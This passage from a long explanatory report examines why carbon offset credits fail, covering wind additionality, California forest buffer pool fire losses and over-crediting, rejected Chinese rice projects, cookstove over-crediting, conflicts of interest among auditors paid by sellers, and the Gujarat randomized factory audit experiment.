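These are expert judgements about whole categories, so the study does not establish that 85% of individual projects were bad. Wind and hydropower make up 4,372 of the 5,655 projects, so anyone who disagrees with the judgements on those two categories will reject most of the 85% figure.

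The case against wind farm credits is that they were too small a part of a project's finances to have much effect on whether it was built. If credits add two or three percentage points to the return, but electricity prices, interest rates and wind conditions can shift it by more, an auditor can hardly tell whether the project depended on the credits. Credits have a much larger effect on the profitability of methane projects. A plant that destroys a waste gas may earn almost nothing except credits, so the credits are the obvious reason to build it.

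However, Cames and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Liu, who concluded that the mechanism had more than twice as much effect on the spread of wind power in China as technology costs and industrial policy did. Liu also thought it could only speed up growth that domestic policy had already started. Many individual farms may still have needed no credits, but Liu's finding is evidence against treating every Chinese wind credit as worthless.

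### The cost of a stricter test

Defenders of the mechanism can rightly reply that any additionality test makes mistakes in both directions, and that a stricter one will reject good projects. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example required the return to stay below 12% even with 10% more output. The dishonest application would fail, but so would an honest one from any similar farm with a true return between about 10.3% and 12%. Credits worth two or three percentage points could be what gets those farms built.

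Where the buyer has a legal limit on emissions, approving a bad project does more harm than rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good project forces the buyer to cut emissions at home or find another credit. That wastes money and deprives a developing country of investment, but it doesn't raise global emissions. Approving a bad project does raise them, because the buyer emits an extra tonne with no reduction elsewhere to offset it. Cames and colleagues found that the mechanism's reforms had mainly simplified the requirements and reduced wrongful rejections, the less harmful mistake.

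Another defence is that the good wind farms may have cut emissions by more than they were credited for, for instance by helping to build an industry. Calel and colleagues calculate that each credit issued to the remaining Indian farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes to make up for the others. Those farms would then have to be responsible for half of all the wind capacity that India built outside the mechanism, which seems unlikely.

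### The projects that find it easiest to apply

A voluntary scheme also has a problem before any auditor gets involved. Adverse selection occurs when the people who sign up are disproportionately those whom the scheme least wants. Imagine that an application costs $200,000 and that the credits are worth $1 million. A company that will certainly build its wind farm gains $800,000 by applying. A company with only a one-in-ten chance of ever opening its farm can expect $100,000 in credits, so it stays away. The first company also has its engineering studies and bank loan ready, which makes the paperwork easier. (An AI developer with good safeguards would likewise find an audit easiest to pass, whether or not the audit changed anything it did.)

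Adding more paperwork can make this worse, because the fee first deters the projects least certain to be built. There is some evidence of selection outside wind power too. *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), by the economists Chen, Ryan and Xu, describes Chinese manufacturers that joined the mechanism with projects such as waste heat recovery. The firms had forecast a 20% fall in emissions, but their emissions rose by 49% over four years. The economists' model attributes 70% of the rise to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and win approval, and the rest to firms using their new efficiency to expand production. The split depends on the model, and firms selected for growth may still have needed help. But an auditor who checked only the new equipment would have missed both effects.

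### Renewable energy credits today

Cames and colleagues recommended excluding most energy projects, with possible exceptions for wind and small hydropower in the least developed countries. A ban on a whole category will shut out some good projects, but no applicant can get round it by adjusting a forecast.

The voluntary market has since become stricter about renewable energy credits. Around 2020 Verra and Gold Standard, another large registry, stopped accepting most new grid-connected renewable projects outside the poorest countries. In August 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market refused its quality label to eight existing renewable energy methodologies, which covered about 236 million unretired credits, because it considered their additionality tests too weak. The label is optional, so owners can still sell those credits without it. The 2021 Glasgow climate agreement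 also allows some of the UN mechanism's old credits to carry over into its successor market.

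## California forest credits: certified carbon that burned

Many of the rainforest and wind credits were worthless when the registry issued them. A forest carbon credit can also be valid when issued and lose its value later if the trees burn. (AI audit findings and safety arguments can expire too, once a developer changes its model.) California's forest programme tries to insure against carbon losses by promising that the carbon will stay in the forest for 100 years and keeping a buffer pool of unsold credits to cover any losses.

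California law caps emissions from polluters that produce about three quarters of the state's total. These companies can meet part of their legal obligation with offset credits, up to 6% from 2026 to 2030 according to Romm and colleagues. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's climate regulator, writes the rules and issues the credits. It had issued more than 267 million by the end of 2024, according to *Carbon offsets* (Cullenward and Burtraw, 2025). Of these, 81% were for forests across the continental United States and parts of Alaska.

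State law requires offsets to be "permanent" but doesn't define the word. CARB chose 100 years, much longer than the 20 to 40 years that private standards tend to require.

### What each project contributes

The rules set the share of its credits that each project must hand over for each type of risk.

| Risk | Share of the project's credits |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2% to 4% |
| Disease and insects | 3% |
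| Other natural disasters, such as wind, ice and flood | 3% |
| Financial and management risks, such as bankruptcy and excessive logging | 1% to 9% |
| All risks together | 8.7% to 19.2% |

Owners who actively manage fire risk get the lower contribution rate for fire. The rate doesn't depend on location, so a forest in upstate New York contributes on the same terms as one in the arid West.

When fire or disease kills trees, the owner surveys the damage and CARB cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne lost, up to the number the project has earned. CARB can use any credit in the pool to cover any kind of accidental loss. The Climate Trust, a project developer, explains that if the owner caused the loss, for instance by logging too much, the seller of the credits has to replace them.

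To see whether 2% to 4% is enough for fire, take a forest with a 0.2% chance of burning in any given year. The chance that it burns at least once in a century is:

*1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 = 18%*

That is far more than 4%, but the comparison is a little unfair, because a fire rarely destroys everything. With an 18% chance of one fire, a 4% contribution covers the expected loss if the fire destroys up to about 22% of the credited carbon, and a 2% contribution covers it up to about 11%.

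The pool also covers carbon that never earned a credit. Owners generally receive credits only for carbon above a baseline, but CARB counts losses from all the standing trees. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley et al., 2022) reports on 74 projects that had earned 121.2 million credits in their first crediting periods and whose forests held 447.5 million tonnes. At that ratio, a fire that releases 10% of a forest's carbon uses up pool credits equal to about 37% of those the project earned, and the 4% contribution breaks even only if the fire releases about 6% of the carbon.

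Badgley and colleagues found no published analysis that justified any of the rates. Journalists who interviewed the pool's designers got the impression that the rates were educated guesses.

### A century's fire reserve, gone in a decade

By January 2022, projects had contributed 31.0 million credits to insure the other 200.5 million, including about 6 million to cover fire. Badgley and colleagues, several of them at CarbonPlan, a nonprofit that studies offset quality, asked how much of that fire reserve was already gone.

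The researchers found six projects with serious fires. CARB had already verified losses of 1.1 million tonnes at two of them. The other four had burned in 2020 and 2021, and owners have 23 months to report losses, so the researchers estimated those losses themselves. For two of these four, they laid US Forest Service maps of burn severity over the project boundaries and calculated how much of the forest had died. For the other two, which had no maps, they used tree death rates from earlier fires in similar forests. They also subtracted carbon that would end up in timber salvaged after the fires.

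This gave losses of 4.6 to 5.7 million tonnes for the four projects and 5.7 to 6.8 million for all six. In less than ten years, fire had therefore used up 95% to 114% of a reserve meant to last a century.

Official figures for two of the projects soon showed that the study had underestimated their combined losses. According to *California forest carbon buffer pool update* (Badgley and Cullenward, 2022), the owner of Montesol, in California, reported a loss of 0.21 million tonnes, slightly below the study's minimum estimate of 0.22 million. The owner of Colville, in Washington State, reported a loss of 3.18 million tonnes for the period studied, well above the maximum estimate of 2.39 million. Wind had also blown down trees at Colville, which probably explains part of the gap.

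Its findings on disease are more speculative. CARB had not yet verified any such losses, so the researchers built scenarios for one disease, sudden oak death, in one species, tanoak. Twenty projects held 14.2 million tonnes of carbon in tanoak.

| Scenario | Credits lost | Share of the disease and insect reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tanoak dies, but only in the cooler forests | 4.7 million | 82% |
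| Half dies, but only where bay laurel, which spreads the disease, also grows | 6.3 million | 110% |
| 80% dies in all twenty projects | 9.1 million | 159% |

Nobody estimated how likely these scenarios were, so they deserve less weight than the fire losses. They are plausible, though, because one of the twenty projects already had a confirmed infection inside its boundary and all of them were within 50 kilometres of one. The reserve also has to cover losses from all other pests and in all other tree species for the rest of the promised century.

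### Forests that burn in the same year

Pooling works best when losses are independent. Imagine 100 equal forests, each with a 0.2% chance of burning in any year. If the fires are independent, five or more forests will burn in the same year about once in 500,000 years. Now suppose the risk is 4% in severe drought years, which come one year in twenty, and zero in all other years. The average is still 0.2%, but five or more forests will burn in the same year about once in 54 years. An actuary who estimated the average correctly could still make the pool much too small for a bad decade.

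California's losses look more like the second case. The 2020 and 2021 fires caused more than 80% of the losses in the 2022 study. *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs* (Badgley, 2024) reports that a record number of enrolled forests burned in 2024. In July 2026, one lightning storm during a drought started large fires in both Opal Mountain, in central Oregon, and Colville, in Washington.

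Certified forest carbon has also burned outside California. Strong El Niño years bring drought to southern Borneo, and fires have burned more than a quarter of the Rimba Raya project there since August 2026. The project has generated over 33.6 million credits under Verra's standard (Badgley, 2026, *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned*). Katingan, another large project in the region, looked relatively untouched, so a shared drought doesn't necessarily burn every project.

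A few very large projects add to the pool's risk. Under California's rules, a project ends automatically if its carbon falls below the baseline, and CARB must then cancel as many pool credits as the project has ever earned. By late 2022, Colville had earned about 15.2 million credits, about half the size of the pool. Fires had just reduced the carbon in its living trees from 82.69 to 73.24 tonnes per acre, and the baseline was 62.84. Another loss slightly larger than that one would have ended the project and required CARB to cancel about half the pool.

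### The state of the pool

By September 2025, wildfire had used up almost 40% of the pool, about twice the share set aside for fire, according to *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025). CARB reported that 28.3 million credits remained, but that figure left out the loss from the Warm Springs project in Oregon, which burned in 2020. Counting that loss would reduce the balance by roughly 10%. CARB and the project's registry had said that the owner reported the loss properly and that technical reasons kept the information from the public, but it was still unpublished five years after the fire.

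The July 2026 fires will reduce the pool further. In *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, Badgley (2026) expected Opal Mountain alone to use up more than 500,000 credits, about 2% of the remaining balance, and Colville to use up at least as many.

CARB can still cover fire losses with credits that owners contributed to the pool for bankruptcy or floods, and Badgley and Cullenward themselves said in 2022 that the pool was not about to collapse. Keith (2021) of The Climate Trust argued in *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects* that new contributions had more than kept up with losses. But new projects can burn too. They strengthen the pool only if they contribute more than they will eventually lose, and the flat fire rate gives CARB no way to ensure this. CARB may also need the bankruptcy credits for actual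 bankruptcies. Badgley and colleagues cite an analysis in which even companies with the top credit rating had about a 20% chance of defaulting within a century, while owners contribute at most 9% for this risk.

A May 2026 study in *Nature* used forest plots, satellite data and machine learning to predict losses from fire, drought and insects across the continental United States. It concluded that the pool would need to be about six times larger to cover a century of expected losses from existing projects, according to the University of Utah's *Carbon markets underestimate risks U.S. forests face from climate change*. Allowing for climate change raised the area likely to suffer a serious fire loss from 10% to 33%. A hundred-year forecast is uncertain, and CarbonPlan took part in the work, so it is not a wholly independent check on the 2022 study. But even a much lower estimate would mean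 that the pool is too small.

It makes more sense to charge by location and turn away the riskiest forests than to raise everyone's contribution sixfold. Projects had contributed 13.4% of their credits on average by 2022, and six times that is about 80%, which would leave an owner little to sell. William Anderegg, the study's senior author, told Utah Public Radio (2026) that the shortfall comes partly from low rates and partly from the many projects in very high-risk places. A flat rate encourages projects in those places because owners of fire-prone land get cheap insurance at other owners' expense.

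An advantage of the basic design is that nobody has to prove fault before CARB replaces the lost carbon. The Corvallis Advocate's *What Happens to Forest Based Carbon Credits after a Wildfire?* follows the Klamath East project in Oregon, whose owner, the timber company Green Diamond, had received nearly one million credits and probably sold them for about $14 million. The project ended in 2024 after a fire. Green Diamond kept the money, and CARB cancelled more than one million credits from the pool. This is a better bargain for the public than it may look, because the alternative is to pursue landowners for damage they didn't cause, perhaps decades later, when some of them will be bankrupt.

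The rules are weak because they let an owner who loses a forest to fire apply again on the same terms. The Klamath East project sought to re-enrol within months. CarbonPlan (2024) accepted that this would not double-count carbon, since CARB had already replaced the lost credits, but warned that re-enrolling risky forests would drain the buffer pool faster.

### Forests that were already above average

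A buffer pool can only replace carbon that a project actually saved. An earlier paper, *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), found that many of California's credits did not represent real carbon savings in the first place.

CARB had tried to avoid the trouble with baselines that sellers choose. Owners can model how they would have logged their land without the programme, but the 100-year average of that forecast cannot fall below "common practice", the average carbon in similar forests across the region. Most of the credits come at the start:

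*upfront credits = carbon in the forest now − average carbon in the baseline*

Nearly all owners forecast the heaviest logging the rules allowed. In 89% of the projects, the baseline was within 5% of common practice, the regional average, so that average largely determined how many credits a forest earned. Although project developers could no longer set the baseline freely, they could still choose which forests to enroll.

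In the Southern Cascades, on the border of California and Oregon, for example, the rules merge three areas into one region. Mixed conifer forest holds an average of 150.5 tonnes per acre in the wettest area, and 120.6 and 100.6 in the two drier ones. The merged average is 121.8. An average forest in the wettest area therefore starts 28.7 tonnes per acre above common practice, and an owner with 10,000 acres could claim about 287,000 credits, before deductions, without changing anything. Most of the region's projects are in the wettest area.

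The most extreme case was a New Mexico project that consisted mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine. The rules let it enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which common practice was zero, and it earned 4.4 million upfront credits. It held less carbon than the average forest of its kind, so it should have received none.

The researchers recalculated the credits for 65 projects, comparing each with Forest Service plots in the same region that had a similar mix of trees. They estimate that 30.0 million of the 102.1 million upfront credits, or 29.4%, were excess (90% confidence interval 20.5 to 38.6 million). This estimate accounts for the minority of projects that received too few credits.

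This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns only whether CARB compared each forest with the right neighbouring forests, which doesn't require guessing what the owners would have done. It therefore misses other errors, such as credits for owners who never planned to log. The estimates for single projects are less certain, especially in Alaska, where more than 9.5 million credits in one area were based on 79 plots.

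The 30.0 million excess credits outnumber the 24.6 million that were in the buffer pool in October 2020. The pool's credits come from the same projects, so some of them are presumably excess too, and cancelling an excess credit would not make up for a tonne that burned.

As with the rainforest baselines, stricter auditing would not have helped, because CARB itself had adopted the misleading average. Under CARB's rules, merging areas should not move an average by more than 10%, but in the Southern Cascades it moved the wet area's average by 19%. CARB responded publicly to the criticism with a short list of questions and answers rather than revising the method.

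Reform has been slow. CARB announced in 2023 that it intended to change the buffer pool, according to an article by Badgley (2023) on the pool's fire losses, and the agency later drafted amendments to its rules on forest losses. Anew, a developer whose projects have generated over 28 million credits, objected to the amendments and said it would strongly reconsider any further investment in the programme's forests. When Mason (2026) reviewed the underlying protocols for a Climate Center webinar in August, they had not had a scientific update in a decade. A state law, SB 840, now requires CARB to report to the legislature by 31 December 2026 on how much offsets contribute to California's climate goals.

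## Rice and cookstove credits: auditors paid by the seller

Verra's rules allowed most of the rainforest baselines, so carbon auditors could honestly approve them. That excuse is much weaker for the auditors of 37 rice projects in China, who had to check whether farmers had changed how they watered their fields.

### Ditches that existed on paper

Bacteria in a flooded rice paddy produce methane, and draining the field from time to time can cut these emissions by up to half. In 2017 Hefei Luyu, a Chinese agricultural technology company, began a venture to spread this practice across Anhui province. It planned at least ten carbon projects with Libra, a Shanghai consultancy. Shell joined in late 2021 as "authorised representative" of ten projects, with rights and responsibilities equivalent to the developer's. It also became a broker for the credits.

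For Climate Home News' *How Shell greenwashed gas with sham Chinese carbon credits*, journalists from two outlets interviewed three farmers in the project areas and saw letters that local authorities had sent to Ecoptima, a risk analysis firm.

| Claim in the project documents | What farmers and officials said |
|---|---|
| More than 16,000 farmers in Tongcheng joined the scheme | A farmer there had never heard of it |
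| Tongcheng had cement ditches and reservoirs by early 2018 | The same farmer said the government hardened the channels in 2023 |
| Yatan Town had cement ditches from 2017 | A farmer said his village still used mud channels |
| Local agricultural bureaus managed the construction | Tongcheng's bureau said it was not part of the project and had no records of it |

Three farmers are a small sample, and local officials may have wanted to distance themselves from projects already under investigation. But Verra, which had the project files, rejected all 37 projects in August 2024, citing overstated project areas, weak evidence of additionality and too little proof that the developers had carried out the work. An analysis of remote sensing data supported the decision.

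The Tongcheng farmer also said that local authorities had promoted periodic draining because water was scarce. So even if farmers drained some fields, they might have done so without the credits.

Project developers also seem to have sized the projects to qualify for a rulebook meant for small projects saving up to 60,000 tonnes a year. The 37 projects averaged 58,200 tonnes, according to Climate Home News' *How Shell cashed in on dubious carbon offsets from Chinese rice paddies*. Verra later listed their small-scale status among its reasons for rejecting them.

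### Four suspended auditors

Carbon Pulse's *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal* (2025) reports that the rejections came after a whistleblower raised concerns. They also followed a 17-month investigation. The four auditing firms could not fully explain to Verra how they had "independently and objectively" checked what the project developers told them. More than 200 other Chinese rice projects were seeking registration when Verra stepped in.

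Verra gave the firms 15 days to propose corrective action. It found their eventual answers inadequate and suspended all four in March 2025 (Verra, 2025): China Classification Society Certification Company, China Quality Certification Center, CTI Certification and TÜV Nord Cert. The suspensions mainly covered farming, forestry and other land use, and TÜV Nord's applied only to projects in China.

Later that year Verra agreed to consider some audits that the firms had already completed, provided the team leader had not worked on the rejected rice projects. This was fair to project developers who had hired the wrong firm. It makes less sense if commercial pressure caused the audit failures, because that pressure would affect every team in the firm.

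In December 2025, Verra rejected four more Chinese projects, which had issued 4.42 million credits, because their auditors could not confirm that the government approvals were authentic (Verra, 2025). According to REDD-Monitor's *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China*, two of the suspended firms, CTI and TÜV Nord, had audited these projects. Verra had similar concerns about ten projects that had already left its registry after issuing 7.1 million credits. It told those projects' auditors, which it had already suspended, to establish whether the approvals existed.

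### Who replaced the credits

Under Verra's definition, compensation means that the responsible company supplies replacement credits, which Verra then cancels, not that buyers get refunds. By the time Verra rejected the rice projects, buyers had already used more than 1.6 million of the 4.56 million credits to offset emissions. Shell, the largest user, retired over a million of them in January 2024, during the investigation, and used at least half of those to market liquefied natural gas as "carbon neutral".

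Verra's *Update on Compensation for VCU from Rejected Rice Cultivation Projects* (2025) divides the debt among three groups of projects. Climate Home News' *House of cards* (2025) reports what happened later.

| Company handling the projects | Projects | Credits owed | Known outcome by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitol and Timing Carbon, as representatives | 5 | 480,000 | Compensated in full |
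| Hefei Luyu, formerly represented by Shell | 10 | 1.86 million | 960,000 replaced with credits from other rejected rice projects |
| Search CO2, formerly Libra | 10 | 2.22 million | None reported; Verra had suspended its account |

Shell and Hefei Luyu ended their agreement less than two weeks after Verra ordered compensation, and Hefei Luyu stopped answering Verra's emails. In Climate Home News' *Shell dodges paying compensation for sham carbon credits in China* (2025), the lawyer and climate economist Danny Cullenward argues that leaving the agreement did not release Shell from its past obligations. Verra said it had no power to oversee arrangements between a project developer and its representative.

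The 960,000 replacement credits came from four other rice projects that Verra had rejected on the same day. An anonymous account holder asked Verra to cancel them, and Verra counted them towards the credits Hefei Luyu had to replace. Verra argued that they were still valid when it cancelled them and that any excess credits from the four projects had to be dealt with separately. This follows Verra's rules but does little for the climate. Suppose a company has used one worthless credit and a second worthless credit is unsold. Cancelling the second prevents another false claim, but the first still has no emission reduction behind it.

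Even by Verra's accounting, about 3.1 million credits still lacked replacements. Only 480,000, about a tenth of the total, may have been properly replaced, and S&P Global notes that Verra did not disclose how. Verra has had the same difficulty with the four projects from December 2025. By May 2026 it could not reach the company that owed the replacements, according to Carbon Pulse's *No response from Chinese developer requested to replace credits, says Verra* (2026). With California's buffer pool, the regulator does not have to find a responsible party that can pay after a fire.

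### Stoves that save less wood than claimed

Cookstove projects hand out stoves that burn less wood than an open fire. In simplified form, the credits come from a multiplication:

*credits per stove = wood saved × share of stoves in use × share of wood that would not grow back × emissions per tonne of wood*

The credit calculation multiplies four inputs, so moderate errors in each can produce a large error in the total. If each input is 75% too high, the project receives about 9.4 times as many credits as it should (1.75^4).

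In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) estimated that the projects they sampled were over-credited by an average factor of 9.2. They compared five crediting methods with published research and their own analysis. Project developers had overstated how many households adopted the stoves and how much they used them, and many families kept cooking on the old fire too. The largest error was in the share of wood that would not grow back. Over-crediting was only 1.5 times under the method that monitored fuel use directly. A factor of 9.2 means that about 11% of the credits were real, the same share that Probst and colleagues reported for cookstoves. The match is probably not independent confirmation, since Probst and colleagues built their assessment from existing studies.

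If the rules accept a generous regional estimate for the share of wood that grows back, an auditor can do little about it. But an auditor can check stove use by visiting kitchens. A reporter for Drilled found Indian projects where such checks would be difficult. One claimed to have distributed 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs, but its documents listed only about 20 user interviews and gave their locations only by state, such as Uttar Pradesh. Another, a cookstove project, submitted user agreements from an earlier project because it had not yet distributed its own stoves.

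Twenty interviews would be too few even if the developer had chosen the households at random and all had answered honestly. If 16 of the 20 said they used the product, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The vague addresses are a worse problem, because nobody can revisit a household and check its answers if the only recorded location is somewhere in Uttar Pradesh.

Remote audits raise a similar concern. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that critics consider a UN-approved stove project in a Myanmar conflict zone "systematically over credited", partly because auditors checked it remotely. The UN plans to review the concerns in February.

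In June 2024 the cookstove company C-Quest Capital disclosed alleged misconduct by its former chief executive, including fraud that led to over-crediting. Federal prosecutors in New York charged him that October, alleging that the company had manipulated survey data about its stoves. In July 2025 Verra described the case as still active, so these were still allegations. Verra also argued that it was unfair to blame auditors for a client's suspected crime.

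Verra has a point, since a determined fraudster can deceive a careful auditor. But protection against dishonest sellers is one of the main reasons to hire an auditor. An auditor might notice that a client's survey was fabricated by revisiting some of the households, but will miss it if they only check the arithmetic.

### Ninety-five bad projects and 21 auditors

In *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility* (2025), Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, examined whether a few careless or dishonest auditing firms could have caused these failures. They picked 95 forest, rice and cookstove projects that Verra or peer-reviewed research had identified as seriously over-credited, and looked up who had audited them.

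The projects had gone through 305 audits, about three each. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 33 Verra-approved auditors were still active in December 2024. Of these, 21 had worked on at least one of the projects.

So the failures were not confined to one or two firms. But the study doesn't provide a failure rate, because the researchers chose only projects that had already gone wrong. An auditor that approved one of these might have correctly cut the credits of fifty others, which would not appear in the sample. The figure of 21 also depends on how many audits each firm does. A firm that has done hundreds is likely to have handled at least one bad project, even if it is better than its rivals.

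The auditors' trade association, IAVVB, accused Giles and Coglianese of "misrepresentation through selective sampling". They replied, correctly, that they had never presented the sample as typical; their report says so explicitly. REDD-Monitor reprinted the exchange in *Caveat emptor*.

Verra objects that only four auditors were responsible for most of the flawed validations in the sample, and that the 95 projects are less than 4% of all those it has validated. Both sides could be right about the auditors, since 21 firms can be involved even if four account for most of the flawed validations. The rice projects alone would produce some concentration, because the same four firms audited all of them. To tell whether Verra's four were unusually bad, one would need to know how many good projects they had validated. Neither the 4% nor the 64% is a failure rate. The 4% counts only projects that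 somebody had already exposed, so using it as a failure rate assumes, without checking, that the rest are sound.

### Fear of losing the client, and honest bias

Giles and Coglianese give two reasons why auditors approve too many credits. The first is an economic conflict of interest. Auditors compete for clients, and an auditor who rejects most of a project's credits is unlikely to be hired again. If research is right that some 80% of credits are not real, an accurate auditor would often have to reject that many. Giles says in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that nobody needs to voice the threat of losing future work.

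She also says that no amount of oversight can compete with this pressure, but that claim may be too strong. For example, if an auditor would lose $400,000 in future work by refusing to approve a bad project, and $5 million if the registry suspended it for approving the project, refusing is the better financial choice when the chance of suspension exceeds 8%. For most of the market's history that chance was probably far lower, since Verra described its 2024 measures against the rice auditors as the first significant sanctions of their kind. But if a strict auditor would also lose all its other clients, as Giles expects, refusing could cost as much as suspension, and the threat of suspension would no longer deter auditors from approving bad projects.

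The second reason is self-serving bias, an unconscious tendency to read evidence in one's own favour or a client's, which occurs even without payment. In laboratory experiments, people told to imagine that they worked for the seller in an invented transaction judged the facts more favourably to the seller. Giles describes another experiment in which financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a small panel. This made them defend their clients' position more strongly, although the researchers had hoped it would make them more careful.

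Ambiguity makes this bias stronger. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* lists the conditions that Giles and Coglianese identify in carbon audits: many judgement calls, often qualitative ones, about things that nobody can directly measure. Giles told Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that she had counted over 100 judgements in a single audit. If each one raised the total by just 1%, the project would end up with 2.7 times the right number of credits, though no single judgement would look unreasonable. (An AI auditor who has to decide whether safeguards are "adequate" would face much the same conditions.)

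Self-serving bias explains the wind farm audits better than the rice audits. Whether a company would have built a wind farm anyway is open to interpretation, but whether a ditch is lined with cement leaves little room for it. The rice audits more likely failed because of negligence, commercial pressure or deception by the developers.

Suspensions can make auditors fear the registry more than the client, but they cannot correct a bias that auditors don't know they have. Someone other than the client could choose and pay the auditor, as in a field experiment with factory audits in Gujarat. That would remove the financial pressure and probably some of the bias, since the auditor would no longer be working for the client.

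### "Who else would?"

Verra replied that the party seeking certification typically pays for the audit in nearly every regulated industry, from food safety to financial accounts, and asked, "Who else would?" It said that what matters is how the system protects auditors' independence, and pointed to accreditation, its own staff's reviews of every audit, and the suspensions. Giles and Coglianese answered that a common practice can still create a conflict of interest, and that carbon auditors are unusually prone to bias because so much of their work is ambiguous.

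Verra's question has practical answers. Lambert Schneider, who also worked on the market-wide assessment by Probst and colleagues, suggested to Climate Home News that registries could hire the auditors and recover the cost through their fees. Isometric, a smaller registry, already selects and pays its auditors, and credit buyers pay Isometric. Giles was not convinced that this solves the problem, and buyers who want cheap credits may not want strict audits either. When an earlier report proposed assigning auditors at random, Verra said this would be complicated and could double the price of an audit if the auditor came from another region.

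IAVVB argued instead that auditors check whether a project conforms to the methodology and the registry's rules, while the registry is responsible for issuing credits. Verra partly agrees, since it told Giles and Coglianese that auditors apply the rules and do not invent them.

This describes the auditor's task accurately, but sellers and registries have told buyers something different. Giles and Coglianese quote Verra's claim that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real". According to Giles, Verra has also recently criticised auditors for missing problems that its methodologies did not require them to look for. If auditors only check conformity, buyers should be told. The argument also does not excuse the rice audits, because a project that never changed the irrigation did not conform to the rules.

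### A referee paid per credit

Neither reply addresses the registry's own financial interest. Climate Home News reports that in 2023 Verra earned close to 80% of its income from a levy on each credit issued. At the current rate of $0.23, the rejected rice projects' 4.56 million credits would bring in about $1.05 million. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the VCM* (2025) points out that the registry also writes the crediting rules. A lenient rule therefore earns it more than a strict one, at least while buyers keep buying.

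Scandals do cost registries money. The global offset market shrank from about $2 billion in 2021 to around $500 million in 2024, according to the Kleinman Center podcast. Verra also rejected the rice projects, even though it depends on issuance fees. But a registry collects the fee when it issues the credit, while a scandal may take years to emerge and then also hurts stricter registries.

Verra has tried to improve auditing through its oversight of audit firms. In April 2026 it published performance results for its auditors (Carbon Pulse, *Verra publishes auditor scorecards, says it's cutting timelines amid digitalisation*, 2026). One stated purpose was to help project developers decide which auditor to hire. A developer has good reason to want a competent auditor whose reports pass Verra's review without delay, but much less reason to hire one with a record of cutting its clients' credits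 by 80%, regardless of its score.

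## Factory audits in Gujarat: what changed when plants no longer chose their auditor

The strongest evidence on whether companies should choose and pay their own auditors comes from factory pollution, not carbon credits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped about half of a group of factories from choosing their auditors and let the rest continue to choose. Critics of carbon auditing often propose the same remedy.

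### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the later experiment. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gas.

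Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable, even though the scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the Gujarat Pollution Control Board strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about $480 per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

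### Four changes at once

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they changed the rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones:

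- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

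Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups. The figures below for all pollutants are derived from their estimates. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
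|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, or false reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particulates: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particulates: backcheck readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The cluster of readings just under the limit is strong evidence that auditors had been inventing numbers, because the backchecks would have shown the same cluster if plants had been aiming for the limit. Auditors still invented some readings under the new rules, since they reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with only 14% in the backchecks.

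In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the change did not come simply from better auditors signing up for the better-paid work. Striking off a few bad firms, as Verra did after the rice scandal, would not have fixed this market.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the reduction in air pollution alone was not statistically significant.

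The size of this effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

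### Which change did the work

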